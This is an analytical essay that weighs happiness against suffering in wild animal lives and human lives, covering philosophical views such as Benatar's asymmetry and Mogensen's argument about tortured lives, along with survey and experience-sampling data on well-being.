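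Opinions about the middle case differ widely. In Browning and Veit's figures for cod, a minute of dying is 1,000 times as bad as a minute of adult life is good. At that rate, a ten-minute death cancels out the good of about seven days of life, and the total in the table is positive. Bentham's Bulldog thinks extreme suffering can be tens of thousands of times as intense as mild suffering, and he wouldn't accept an extra week of life if it meant ten minutes of torture. If dying were 20,000 times as bad as ordinary life is good, a ten-minute death would cancel out 139 days, and the total would be negative even if the 900 youngest animals felt nothing.

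Browning and Veit give some reasons to think that deaths are less painful than they look. Most predators kill quickly once they catch their prey, often with a bite to the skull or neck, because live prey might escape. Severe injury can also numb pain for a while. The explorer David Livingstone described being caught by a lion as "dreamy", and noticed his wounds only after he escaped. In experiments, rats that have just seen a cat become less sensitive to pain, and a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids reverses the effect. This makes sense if the main purpose of pain is to make animals avoid danger and rest while they heal, since pain during an attack would only distract them from escaping.

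Tomasik accepts that numbing sometimes happens but doubts that it usually does. Many animals keep struggling; he describes a video in which a warthog screams for about two and a half minutes while a predator suffocates it. He also notes that the same reasoning would imply that brutal slaughter on farms is painless, which most animal welfare scientists don't believe.

Shock doesn't help an animal that starves. Browning and Veit reply that slow deaths are usually less intense, and that a week of illness is short compared with most lifetimes. They concede that this may not hold for very short lives, but argue that such lives can't contain much suffering anyway. That is true of one hatchling, but the table has 900. If each spent its only day starving, and that day were just 14 times as bad as an ordinary day is good, their suffering would cancel out everything the other 100 animals enjoyed.

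### What the rest of life is like

The value of +1 for an ordinary day is also an assumption. Tomasik suspects that everyday life is often unpleasant for wild animals. They can't go indoors when it rains or eat whenever they are hungry, and they have to keep watching for predators. Those that seem calm may be hiding their distress, because predators pick out prey that looks sick or injured.

Browning and Veit think that writers on this subject list the sources of suffering and forget the sources of pleasure. Discomfort often leads to pleasure. A hungry animal can enjoy finding food, tasting it and feeling full, and a cold one can enjoy curling up in a warm den. Animals also have pleasures that don't relieve any discomfort. Young animals play, and many species groom each other, court, mate and raise young. Birds' brains release natural opioids in connection with singing, which suggests that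 they enjoy it. Exploring may be rewarding in itself, because animals that enjoy it will learn useful things.

They also suggest that simply being alive may feel mildly good to an animal when nothing in particular is wrong. This resembles the positive baseline mood that Diener and Diener proposed for humans, but differs from Nagel's idea because the animal would actually feel the pleasure. If there is such a baseline, it matters more than any of the other pleasures because it fills so much time. The evidence for it is thin, consisting mainly of an argument that animals would try harder to survive if they liked being alive. A strong fear of danger would motivate them just as well.

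The total in the life table depends heavily on a few adults because they do most of the living. If an ordinary day were worth +5 instead of +1, the harm of a death would have to be 68 rather than 13.6 to cancel the good. If the ten long-lived animals had neutral days, the break-even harm would fall to 3.6. If everyone's first 30 days were bad, at −1 each, and only later days were good, it would be 5.8. Adult pleasures hardly affect how good the typical individual's life is, because it dies before adulthood.

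Play and social pleasure therefore make a better case for the lives of some species than of others. A young mammal may get weeks of warmth, milk and play before it dies. A fish larva has no parent to feed it and probably doesn't play, so any enjoyment would have to come from eating, exploring and the supposed pleasure of being alive. Insects vary too. A commenter on *The expected value of wild animal welfare is framed by age-specific survivorship*, Hecht's summary of his work, suggested that childhood may be the best part of life for some plant-eating insects. Leaf miners, for example, spend it inside a leaf, surrounded by food and partly hidden from predators.

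Fear is harder to assess. Browning and Veit note that a chase usually lasts only a minute or two, but prey animals also change where they feed and how much they breed when predators are nearby. Tomasik cites research showing that elk alter their behaviour almost constantly when wolves are around. An elk that keeps checking for wolves might be terrified, or it might be like a person who looks both ways before crossing a road. Browning and Veit favour the second interpretation, because constant stress weakens the immune system and evolution should tend to limit it.

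### What researchers have measured in the field

Field studies give some idea of what young animals go through. According to a review that Hecht cites, predators account for almost twice as large a share of deaths among young mammals and reptiles as among adults, while in birds the causes differ little with age. Young Eurasian lynx most often die of disease or starvation. Chinstrap penguins become more likely to starve when their parents stop feeding them. Hecht reasons that when many animals starve to death, many survivors must also be going hungry. If so, death records are also evidence of hunger among living animals.

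Records of this kind are a limited guide to welfare, because a sudden accident can kill an animal that was comfortable a moment earlier, while loneliness or a mild infection can spoil another's life for years without killing it. So researchers also look for signs of poor welfare in living animals.

In the Seychelles warblers of Cousin Island, one of the best-studied wild populations, malaria infection, the proportion of red cells in the blood, and the shortening of telomeres all vary with age. Telomeres are the caps on the ends of chromosomes, and they wear down faster under stress. Birds between about one and three years old have a higher proportion of red cells than birds in their prime, perhaps because competing for territory is hard work. In a study of four other songbird species, a blood measure of stress was related to how common malaria was, but infection levels did not differ significantly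 between young and old birds.

Telomeres are useful because they record stress that builds up over months or years. Starling chicks that have to compete with their siblings age faster by this measure, especially the weaker ones. But telomeres would not register a minute of agony just before death, so researchers have used stress hormones to study that. Right whales that died after stranding had much higher levels in their droppings than whales entangled in fishing gear, which in turn had much higher levels than whales killed quickly by ships. Red deer that hunters shot had lower levels than those they chased with dogs. Studies like these could eventually replace the guesses about D in the life table. At present they mostly cover large mammals and deaths caused by people, which are a small fraction of deaths in the wild.

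The evidence on lasting fear comes mainly from laboratories. In one set of experiments, mice exposed to a cat for five minutes still had memory problems up to four weeks later. But wild mice usually have a way to escape, and these mice did not.

All these measures record what happens in the body, so feelings have to be inferred from them. A mildly unpleasant experience might shorten telomeres much more than a very unpleasant one. In a 2023 review of these measures, Michaël Beaulieu of Wild Animal Initiative stressed that their relationship to feelings is complex, and he recommended using several at once and repeating the measurements.

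Another approach is to judge the animal's whole situation. The Five Domains model, which vets and welfare scientists developed for animals in human care, uses nutrition, environment, health and behaviour to infer a fifth domain, the animal's mental state. Researchers have adapted it for wild horses in Australia and elsewhere by grading what they can see of each horse. The grades rank horses from worse off to better off, but researchers can't put them directly into Hecht's formula because nobody knows whether the steps between grades are equal.

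Researchers are also looking for methods that don't require catching the animals. Pigs' grunts and goats' calls change with their emotions, so small recorders attached to wild animals might pick up signs of distress. Stress changes the gut bacteria of mice, so droppings could carry similar information. Scientists can already read pain in the faces of laboratory mice and rats, and might be able to do the same with their wild relatives. It is much less clear how anyone would apply these methods to a fish larva or a beetle.

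Progress is slow partly because few people have worked on the question. Sandler and Palmer (2025), in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering*, point out that conservationists have historically focused on species and ecosystems rather than individual animals. Ecologists know even survival rates less well for young animals than for adults, because many of the young die or leave before anyone counts them.

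Even with better field data, hormone levels or telomere lengths could show that one bird is worse off than another, but not whether either bird's life is better than no life at all. Hecht therefore proposes a relative index, which shows whether most members of a species live through the better or the worse parts of a full lifespan. A species could score high even if every part of that lifespan were bad.

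Tomasik prefers to judge how much pleasure and pain wild animals feel by watching videos of them and reading about their lives. He admits that this can lead people to see human emotions where there are none, but he trusts it more than abstract models. He also doubts that facts are the main source of disagreement. In a reply to Groff, he wrote that it will always be obvious to him that suffering dominates in nature, because he believes no amount of pleasure in other animals can outweigh truly unbearable suffering.

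## The case that happiness does not simply offset suffering

Tomasik believes that pleasure in other animals never outweighs unbearable suffering. This is a belief about value, so no field study could refute it. The life table for the 1,000 hatchlings was based on the opposite assumption, because it subtracted the harm of their deaths from the good of their ordinary days.

Any claim that a life or a world is net positive relies on a rate of exchange of this kind:

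balance = G − wS

Here G is the amount of happiness, S is the amount of suffering, and w is how much suffering counts compared with equally intense happiness. Classical utilitarians, who judge a world by its total pleasure minus its total pain, set w at 1. If w is 3, a life with twice as much happiness as suffering is bad on balance. Strict negative utilitarians count only suffering, so they would call a life of 95% happiness and 5% suffering bad even if the person living it were glad to be alive.

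Some philosophers reject the idea of subtracting suffering from happiness. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering*, Clark Wolf thinks pleasure is good but not a true opposite of suffering, so it can't cancel suffering out.

The case for expansion therefore depends on both how much good it takes to make up for a given amount of bad and how much of each the future will probably contain, two ratios that *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* distinguishes. Two people who agree about what the future will contain can still disagree about settling other planets if they differ on how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering.

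### Benatar's asymmetry

Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), restates his argument that coming into existence is always a harm. It starts from four claims:

1. It is bad when someone feels pain.
2. It is good when someone feels pleasure.
3. It is good when there is no pain, even if nobody exists to benefit.
4. It is not bad when there is no pleasure, unless someone exists who misses out on it.

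Suppose a woman, Jane Doe, would have an exceptionally happy life that included some pain. As far as pain goes, never existing is better for her, by the first and third claims. As far as pleasure goes, existing is no better for her, because she wouldn't miss anything if she never existed. Never existing is better in one respect and worse in none, so it is better overall. The amounts of pleasure and pain don't matter, so even if her life were blissful apart from one stubbed toe, it would have been better for her never to exist. Brown, a philosopher at Glasgow, quotes Benatar as saying that a life with no pain at all would be "neither a harm nor a benefit".

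Benatar supports the third and fourth claims by arguing that they explain four judgments many people make. We have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. It is odd to have a child for the child's own sake, but not odd to remain childless to spare a child from suffering. Parents can regret, for a child's sake, that they created a child who suffers, but nobody can regret for a child's sake that they didn't create a happy one. And we are sad for people who suffer in distant places but not for the happy people who might have lived on uninhabited planets, so if Benatar is right about this judgment, an empty planet is no loss to anyone.

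Other philosophers offer different explanations. Thaddeus Metz suggests that it is permissible to start a life only if it would be worth continuing. Benatar replies that this restates the first judgment instead of explaining it. Elizabeth Harman suggests that we have strong reasons not to cause suffering and much weaker reasons to cause happiness, which would explain the difference in duties without making absent happiness irrelevant. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, finds this incomplete because it doesn't explain why giving an existing person several more decades of happiness seems far more important than creating a new person who will enjoy as many.

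Ben Bradley argues that the four claims conflict. If calling pleasure good means it is better than its absence, then its absence must be worse, which contradicts the fourth claim. Benatar answers that pleasure is better only than the kind of absence that deprives someone.

Draper accepts all four claims but rejects the conclusion. She holds that pain is bad unconditionally, whereas pleasure has value only if the person exists at some time, so there are two standards for judging Jane's life. If Jane exists, her pleasure counts, and her life is much better than nothing. If she never exists, only the pain she would have had counts, and never existing is better. Draper sees no reason to favour either standard, so she concludes that the two outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. She prefers this result because it avoids saying that a wonderful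 life is worse than none. That reason won't persuade Benatar, who accepts that a wonderful life is worse than none, but Draper's argument shows that his conclusion doesn't follow from his four claims alone.

Draper also stresses that Benatar is asking what is better for Jane, not what is better for the world. She thinks that a happy life may improve the world even if it doesn't benefit the person who lives it. Someone could therefore accept the asymmetry and still agree with Singer that the Peopled Universe is better than the empty one. (Benatar has a separate argument that people overrate their own lives.)

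### Mogensen's argument about tortured lives

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, allows that happy lives can be good and still derives a limit on what they can make up for. His argument concerns two kinds of bad life. A tortured life is one of extreme agony, and a lousy life is only just not worth living. He needs two main premises:

- Some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is worse than any number of lousy lives.
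- However many good lives someone adds to the world, adding enough lousy lives alongside them makes the whole addition a change for the worse.

The first premise rules out the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough number of people with lousy lives would be worse than ten billion people in agony. Mogensen also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that these rankings are consistent with each other, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it.

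Suppose one tortured life were no worse than a million lousy ones. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than two million lousy ones, and ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten million billion lousy ones. That contradicts the first premise. The same reasoning works for any number in place of a million, so a single tortured life must be worse than any number of lousy lives.

By the second premise, adding a vast population of blissful people would make things worse overall if enough lousy lives were added with them. Replacing all those lousy lives with one tortured life would make the result worse still. This holds however large the blissful population is, so no number of blissful lives can make up for one tortured life.

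Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion, but he thinks every way of avoiding it has a drawback. The conclusion seems to imply that extinction would be desirable, because the future will almost certainly include at least one tortured life. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* points out that the conclusion only compares good lives with terrible ones. Killing everybody could be very bad for other reasons, and humanity might eventually prevent more suffering than it causes. The point about killing does little to support expansion, because leaving other planets empty doesn't kill anybody.

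Giving up the assumption that we can rank any two populations makes little practical difference. It would then take a large group of tortured lives, not just one, to outweigh all possible happiness. Mogensen suggests that ten billion is a reasonable size for this group, and cites an estimate of 10<sup>28</sup> expected future people. The group would reach ten billion if one future life in a billion billion were that bad.

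Rejecting the first premise usually means accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, which implies that ten billion people in agony would be better than a large enough number of people whose lives are only a little disappointing. Classical utilitarians already accept this. A compromise is to say that neither population is worse. Mogensen shows that, on this view, if the future held enough tortured lives, however many blissful lives it also held, it would be no worse for all sentient life to vanish instantly than to continue.

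To reject the second premise, we must accept that some lives are so good that they justify creating any number of lousy ones. Lexical total utilitarianism implies this. It gives each life one score for what is deeply important, such as autonomy or meaning, and a second for minor pleasures and pains. The second score matters only to break ties in the first. If an excellent life scores (1, 0) and a lousy one (0, −1), then one excellent life plus a trillion lousy ones totals (1, −1,000,000,000,000), which ranks above an empty world at (0, 0).

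This matters for wild animals because there are so many of them, including about 10,000 trillion ants. Mogensen suggests that the lives of most animals that die young may be only slightly bad, because they are short and the animals may be barely conscious. If so, the best human lives could outweigh all of them together. But a defender of this theory must also accept creating any number of beings who would be slightly better off not existing, as long as one excellent life comes with them. The theory doesn't make tortured lives negligible, because their first score is negative.

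### A happy majority and a minority in agony

Magnus Vinding, who writes for the Center for Reducing Suffering, has criticised *What We Owe the Future* for leaving this subject out. Vinding thinks that even if creating happy people is good, as MacAskill argues, happy lives might not make up for miserable ones. He imagines a huge civilisation in which almost everyone is happy but a small minority live in extreme, unrelenting agony. In a population of 10<sup>15</sup>, the figure Gottlieb cites for future people, a minority of one in a thousand would be a trillion people.

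The repugnant conclusion, which MacAskill discusses at length, doesn't require anyone to have a miserable life. Vinding thinks the "very repugnant conclusion" is more relevant. It holds that enough lives barely worth living could make up for any number of hellish ones. According to Vinding, MacAskill considers it the strongest objection to the view he favours. Vinding also objects to MacAskill's low critical level for new lives, because the analysis behind it left out theories that give suffering extra weight.

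These criticisms identify a serious gap in MacAskill's case, but they don't prove that the happy majority can't compensate for the suffering minority. One test is Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one neglected child. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who leave. Mogensen thinks this is because the city is using the child. When he imagines her in a distant country, where rescuing her would happen to destroy the city's happiness, he no longer feels that the happiness must be sacrificed. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that her suffering is mild compared with the worst possible, and that destroying a happy city may be wrong for other reasons. A fairer question is whether to create the city and the child, which is also the choice settlers would face.

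### The trouble with a threshold

Those who think some suffering is too bad for happiness to offset need to explain where such suffering begins. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Clarifying lexical thresholds* describes one proposal, which sets the threshold at suffering so intense that the sufferer can't consent to it.

Classical utilitarians reply that any such threshold leads to absurd comparisons. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, imagines one person in scalding water at 200 degrees Fahrenheit. It would be worse for 100 people to be in water at 199.99 degrees, and worse again for 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees. If every step makes things worse, the last situation, with a vast number of people in baths that are slightly too hot, is worse than the first. If those baths are at 110 degrees, the sequence takes 9,000 steps and ends with 10<sup>18,000</sup>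 people. Anyone who still thinks the scalding is worse has to find a step where multiplying the victims by 100 doesn't make up for cooling the water by a hundredth of a degree.

The consent proposal identifies such a step, the temperature at which a person could no longer agree to stay in the water. But two people in water just above and just below that temperature would feel almost exactly the same.

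Vinding (2020) argues in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* that extreme suffering can have priority over mild suffering without a sharp break between neighbouring levels. One way to do this is to cap the total badness of each kind of pain. Suppose the total badness of mild pains can approach 20 but never exceed it, however many people have them. One moderate pain has a badness of 15, and the total for moderate pains can approach 40 but never exceed it. One extreme pain has a badness of 30. Enough moderate pains are then worse than one extreme pain, and enough mild pains are worse than one moderate pain, but no number of mild pains is worse than one extreme pain. Bentham's Bulldog objects that caps make the badness of one person's pain depend on how many other people are in pain, even in distant galaxies.

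Thresholds also cause problems with risk. Suppose we could either prevent everyone on Earth from stubbing a toe or take a minuscule chance of preventing one person from being tortured. If no number of stubbed toes is as bad as torture, it seems we should take the chance. Defenders of thresholds could ignore tiny probabilities, but even a tiny risk becomes a near certainty if people run it often enough.

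Intuitions about these cases may be unreliable. Bentham's Bulldog notes that people will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000, so they probably can't grasp how bad a vast number of small pains would be. In *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, Vinding (2022) answers that people may also fail to grasp how intense the worst suffering is.

The sequence of baths involves only pain, so to show that happiness can offset torture, a utilitarian must add the premise that enough happiness can make up for any number of mild pains. *Against negative utilitarianism* discusses Simon Knutsson's suggestion that the value of happiness might have a ceiling of, say, a million units, while some suffering is as bad as two million. If so, happiness can't make up for that suffering, or for a large enough number of headaches. Even if there is no ceiling, the argument shows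 only that some finite amount of happiness would be enough, not whether w is 1 or a million.

### How people trade happiness against suffering

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, tried to find out what rate ordinary people use. In one experiment, 356 Americans imagined a world of 1,000 people, some happy and the rest unhappy. The scale ran from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss imaginable), with −1 and +1 barely different from neutral. Participants said what percentage of people would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. The last column of the table shows the percentage at which the scores would cancel out if "mild" means 1 and "extreme" means 100.

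| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average percentage required | Percentage at which scores cancel out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Extreme | 72% | 50% |
| Mild | Extreme | 82% | 99% |
| Extreme | Mild | 62% | 1% |
| Mild | Mild | 65% | 50% |

When happiness and suffering were equally intense, participants gave suffering more weight. But they made surprisingly little allowance for intensity. They drew the line between a good world and a bad one at roughly 82% of people at +1 and 18% at −100, even though the average score in that world is about −17. Calculating w from their answers would give about 2.6 in the first row, 0.05 in the second and 160 in the third.

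Participants may also have imagined the suffering as more intense than the happiness. In another experiment, Caviola and colleagues told 278 people that the feelings were mild and exactly equal in intensity. The average participant still wanted about 62% of people to be happy, or each person to be happy about 60% of the time. However, the most common answer was 51%, the answer a classical utilitarian would give.

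However, in two experiments with 157 and 369 participants, people thought that adding one very happy person to a world was about as good as adding one very unhappy person was bad. This is evidence that most people don't see creating happy people as neutral. MacAskill cites this result in his book, and Vinding complains that he leaves out the other results.

The difference reappeared when the populations were larger. Another 789 people chose between civilisations that differed only in size, and had to assume that neither would become overcrowded or run out of resources. They preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. When everyone was unhappy, they preferred the smaller population, and more strongly as the numbers grew. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*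 cites this as support for giving priority to preventing futures with many miserable beings.

The wording of the question can affect people's answers more than the intensity of the feelings described. In a pilot study, the same researchers asked 172 people to imagine a button that would create a world with ten suffering people, and asked how many happy people that world would also need before they would push it. The median answer was 100 happy people for each one who suffered. In another pilot, the median ratio was between 3 and 4 when the researchers asked for a percentage, and 8.5 when they asked how many times larger the happy group should be.

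*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry from these experiments to the life ratings in the World Happiness Report and gets a negative total for the world. But a rate that changes this much with the wording is a poor basis for calculating the world's value.

### If 95% of new lives were good and 5% were terrible

Suppose that settlers create a million lives, of which 950,000 are good and 50,000 are terrible, meaning much worse than just below neutral. The 5% figure is invented. The views disagree about this case.

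| View | Verdict on the new lives |
|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Good if a terrible life is less than 19 times as bad as a good one is good |
| Suffering counts three times as much | Good if a terrible life is less than about 6 times as bad |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | Bad |
| Benatar's asymmetry | Worse for all million people than never existing, if even the good lives contain some pain |
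| Draper's version | Worse for the 50,000; neither better nor worse for the 950,000 |
| No happiness offsets a tortured life | Bad if even one of the lives is that terrible |
| Lexical total utilitarianism | Good if the deep goods outweigh the deep harms; bad if the good lives are merely pleasant |
| Average answers in the main experiments | Good, since 95% is above the 72% or 82% required |
| Median answer in the button study | Bad, since 19 happy people for each unhappy one is far short of 100 |

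The button study is the closest of the experiments to a decision about expansion, because it asked people whether to create a new world.

The views also differ on how much it would help to make terrible lives rarer. If 1% of the new lives were terrible and the rest were good, a classical utilitarian could call the settlement good even if each terrible life were 98 times as bad as a good life is good. For someone who thinks happiness can't offset terrible lives, only the number of such lives matters. A settlement a thousand times as large, with a hundredth of the original share of terrible lives, would still contain ten times as many of them.

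## What moment-to-moment measures show about human lives

Applying any exchange rate between happiness and suffering to real lives requires an estimate of how much of each those lives contain. Researchers have collected millions of reports of how people felt at particular moments, which is the kind of record a hedonist needs. The reports make it likely that most of the participants' waking time was pleasant, but they provide much less evidence about how bad the rest was.

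### From memories to moments

People don't add up their past feelings when asked how good the past year was, so asking them once can't replace moment-to-moment measures, though it would be cheaper. Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, describe an experiment in which people twice held a hand in painfully cold water. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant but less so. When participants chose which trial to repeat, they tended to pick the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

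Kahneman and Riis explain this by the peak-end rule. People judge a past experience roughly by averaging its most intense moment and its last one, and largely ignore how long it lasted, which psychologists call duration neglect. Kahneman and Krueger (2006) report in *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being* that average pain in this experiment reached 8.4 on a 0–14 scale after a minute, then fell to about 6.5 by the end of the longer trial. Averaging peak and end gives 8.4 for the short trial and (8.4 + 6.5) ÷ 2 = 7.45 for the long one, so people remember the long one as better.

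Experience sampling avoids this problem. A phone or handheld computer prompts people at random moments of the day, and they report what they are doing and how they feel right then. If they answer every prompt, the reports are a fair sample of their waking hours. But the method is expensive and a nuisance for participants, so Kahneman, Krueger and others developed day reconstruction as a substitute. Participants divide the previous day into episodes, such as a commute or a lunch, and note where they were and who was with them. They then rate about a dozen feelings for each episode, from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very much"). Recalling the details first is meant to revive the memory of what each episode was like.

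Asking about particular episodes changes the results. Child care came second when women in Texas rated how much they liked 13 activities in general, but ninth in the diaries of similar women.

The evidence that day reconstruction matches experience sampling is weaker. Kahneman and Krueger compared 909 working women in Texas, who had reconstructed a day, with people in a separate experience-sampling study. In both groups, tiredness was lowest around noon rather than rising steadily through the day. Negative feelings were also fairly rare with both methods. The Texan women felt at least slightly happy 95% of the time and at least slightly angry 23% of the time.

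However, the two studies had different participants, and the comparison of tiredness used standardised scores, which show how a feeling rises and falls but not whether its overall level differed between the studies. Day reconstruction could therefore correctly capture how feelings change over the day but still make them seem slightly better than they were.

### How much of the day is unpleasant

The U-index is the share of waking time in which a person's strongest feeling is negative. If someone rates their stress at 5 and their happiness at 4 during a meeting, the meeting counts as unpleasant. Three such hours in a 16-hour day give a U-index of about 19%. The measure works well when people use rating scales differently. One person may never give a rating above 4 while another often gives 6s, but both can say which of their feelings was strongest.

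In *National Time Accounting*, Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2007) estimated the U-index for the United States using a shorter telephone version of day reconstruction. In 2006, interviewers asked 3,982 people to describe the previous day, then picked three 15-minute intervals at random and asked how happy, sad or stressed they had been during each and how much pain they had felt. Overall, 18.6% of the time was unpleasant. The share was 7% for sport and exercise, 18% for watching television, 27% for paid work and 34% for looking after another adult.

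The team also compared 810 women in Columbus, Ohio, with 820 in the French city of Rennes. The Americans were twice as likely to call themselves very satisfied with their lives, yet they spent more of their time in an unpleasant state (18.8%, compared with 16.0% for the French). Krueger and colleagues suspect that Americans describe their lives more emphatically, which would affect satisfaction ratings but not the U-index. The French women also spent their time somewhat differently, which accounted for between a third and two fifths of the U-index gap.

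People differ widely around these averages. The worst-off fifth of women spent 57.5% of the day in an unpleasant state in Columbus and 49.0% in Rennes. Kahneman and Krueger found that a tenth of the Texan women accounted for 38% of all unpleasant time. That is 3.8 times the average per woman, so if they were awake for about as long as everyone else, roughly two thirds of their day was unpleasant.

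Each of these women described only one day, so some were presumably having a bad one, but the differences between them weren't all luck. When the researchers interviewed a group of women again two weeks later, those who had felt better the first time tended to feel better the second time. Among the Texan women, the third with the most symptoms of depression spent 31% of their time in an unpleasant state, compared with 13% for the third with the fewest.

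The same data provide a modest check on the argument from progress. Krueger and colleagues took the U-index of each activity in 2006 and applied it to time diaries going back to 1965. By this measure, unpleasant time fell only from 20.1% to 19.6% in 40 years, although the country became much richer. But the calculation counts only changes in how people spend their time, so it would miss any improvement within an activity, such as safer work or a less painful visit to the doctor.

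### What a share of time leaves out

Like Diener and Diener's definition of positive mood, the U-index ignores intensity. Krueger and colleagues compare it to a poverty rate, which counts the poor but doesn't show how poor they are. Leaving out intensity is a reasonable compromise when comparing countries, but a serious gap when judging whether a life is good on balance.

Suppose that 19% of a person's time is unpleasant and the other 81% is pleasant. If p is the average intensity of the pleasant moments and u that of the unpleasant ones, the balance is

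81p − 19u

The total is zero when u is about 4.3 times p (81 ÷ 19). If unpleasant moments are on average more than 4.3 times as intense as pleasant ones, the total is negative even though most of the time is pleasant. The table gives the break-even ratio for other groups.

| Group | Share of time unpleasant | How many times as intense unpleasant moments must be to cancel the pleasant ones |
|---|---|---|
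| Americans in the telephone survey | 19% | 4.3 |
| Women in Rennes | 16% | 5.3 |
| Worst-off fifth in Rennes | 49% | 1.04 |
| Worst-off fifth in Columbus | 57.5% | 0.74 |
| Worst-off tenth in Texas | about 67% | about 0.5 |

For most people, 4.3 seems a fairly safe margin. A typical unpleasant episode is something like a stressful hour at work, and ordinary stress is probably not four times as intense as ordinary contentment. But a few terrible moments can raise the average a lot. The balance would be negative if 99 out of 100 unpleasant moments were exactly as intense as pleasant ones and the hundredth were more than about 330 times as intense. Those extreme moments would take up less than two minutes a day. For the worst-off fifth in Columbus, the balance on the day they described was negative even if their unpleasant moments were slightly milder than their pleasant ones.

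The ratings alone can't establish how intense the moments were. A 6 isn't necessarily twice as intense as a 3, and someone who rates a stressful afternoon 6, the top of the scale, can't rate a kidney stone any higher.

The break-even figures also depend on how the researchers define an unpleasant episode. In Columbus, they counted an episode as unpleasant if any one of three negative feelings was stronger than happiness. When they required at least two to be stronger, the share of unpleasant time fell from 18.8% to 10.1%, which raises the break-even figure from 4.3 to 8.9. The gap between the two cities stayed about the same. So the index is more reliable for comparing how two groups feel than for measuring how close either group is to zero.

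Two economists have raised more basic objections. George Loewenstein thinks that moment-to-moment happiness leaves out most of what makes life worthwhile. In *Rejoinder*, Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2009) concede that their measures leave out meaning and fulfilment, but maintain that the U-index captures "a good deal of what makes life miserable". William Nordhaus argued that feelings have no natural zero and no standard unit, so numbers for them can't be compared between people. The team replied that a runner can tell whether a jog is more enjoyable than painful without sharing a unit with anyone else. This reply is a good defence of the U-index, which needs only a ranking of one person's feelings at one time. It doesn't help with adding up the good and bad in a life, because that requires a unit.

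### Millions of reports from smartphones

Smartphones have made experience sampling much cheaper. The largest American dataset comes from Matthew Killingsworth of the Wharton School, who collected 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed adults, or about 52 each. He explains in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* that they answered "How do you feel right now?" by marking a point on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Only 5.5% of the answers were at the top of the scale, and in every income group fewer than one person in 200 averaged the top score.

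Only the ends of this scale had labels, so a mark just below the middle could mean that someone felt slightly bad or only less good than usual. We therefore can't assume that the middle is neutral and count the answers on either side as good or bad. Killingsworth designed the study to compare people with different incomes, which doesn't require a neutral point, and his later work, up to November 2025, has also focused on money.

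The results on income bear on how much daily life improves with living conditions. Each doubling of income was associated with about the same improvement in feelings, among both lower and higher earners. But the correlation was only 0.09, so income accounted for less than 1% of the differences between people in how they felt. Income's correlation with life satisfaction was 0.17. People's sense of control over their lives statistically accounted for about three quarters of the link between income and feelings, but that doesn't prove that control makes higher earners feel better.

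*Back to Edgeworth?* (Krekel and MacKerron, 2023), an even larger British study, analysed 2,235,733 responses from 30,936 people who used an iPhone app between 2010 and 2017. The app asked them at random times how happy they felt and what they were doing. Krekel and MacKerron estimated how much each activity changed a person's happiness, then worked out how much extra income would have the same effect. By this method, replacing an hour of waiting with other activities is worth £12.20, and replacing an hour of commuting £8.40.

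These prices rank hours from better to worse, but they don't show whether any hour is worse than no experience at all. People would pay to shorten even a mildly pleasant wait in a queue if they could spend the time on something delightful.

### The hours people would skip

The blog post *40% of the average life isn't worth living* describes a study, discussed in MacAskill's book, in which three psychologists contacted 8,500 people at random times and asked what they were doing and how long it would last. Participants then said whether they would skip to the end of the activity if doing so had no bad consequences. Someone making tea, for example, could skip to drinking it. On average, people would have skipped about 40% of their waking time, or nearly six and a half hours a day.

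The study was unpublished when MacAskill cited it in 2022, and the blogger looked for a paper but found none. The blogger still accepted the result and concluded that the skipped hours were worse than nothing. If so, the margin of good over bad is much thinner than the U-index suggests. With 60% of time good and 40% bad, the balance would be negative if bad moments were on average more than 1.5 times as intense as good ones. MacAskill also describes a companion study that accounted for intensity and found that good experiences still outweighed bad ones on average.

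But people can want to skip something they enjoy. Someone reading a good book on a comfortable two-hour train ride to see an old friend might well skip the journey because they are eager to arrive. They would lose two pleasant hours without gaining any more time with the friend, but that is easy to overlook when answering a quick question. Kahneman and Riis considered a similar measure, which asks people whether they are impatient for the present situation to end, and warned that the answers partly reflect what people expect to happen next.

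A comparison with the U-index suggests that this happens often. People would skip 40% of the day, but in the telephone survey only about 19% of the day was unpleasant, meaning that a negative feeling was the strongest. If the same share applies here, people would skip at least 21% of the day even though no negative feeling was the strongest during that time. This calculation is rough because the two studies had different participants.

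The opposite mistake is also possible. Someone sitting with a dying parent might refuse to skip a single minute, even though every minute is painful, because being there matters to them. That counts in favour of the time they spend there on a desire theory of welfare, but not on a hedonist one.

### The people and moments that researchers miss

Killingsworth wrote in 2021 that he knew of no experience-sampling study with a representative sample. His own participants were all employed and aged 18 to 65. The British app users were 33 on average, and nearly nine in ten described their health as good or better. The telephone survey of Americans was designed to be representative, but only 37% of those approached completed it.

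None of these studies included infants or took place in a poor country, and they probably included very few people who were dying or gravely ill. In the American telephone survey, people in households with incomes below $30,000 spent 22.5% of their time in an unpleasant state, compared with 15.7% for those above $100,000. The difference suggests that unpleasant time might be more common in poor countries, but even $30,000 would be a high household income in much of the world. The survey of 160 countries in the World Database of Happiness included poorer countries, but its questions were about the whole of the previous day rather than particular moments.

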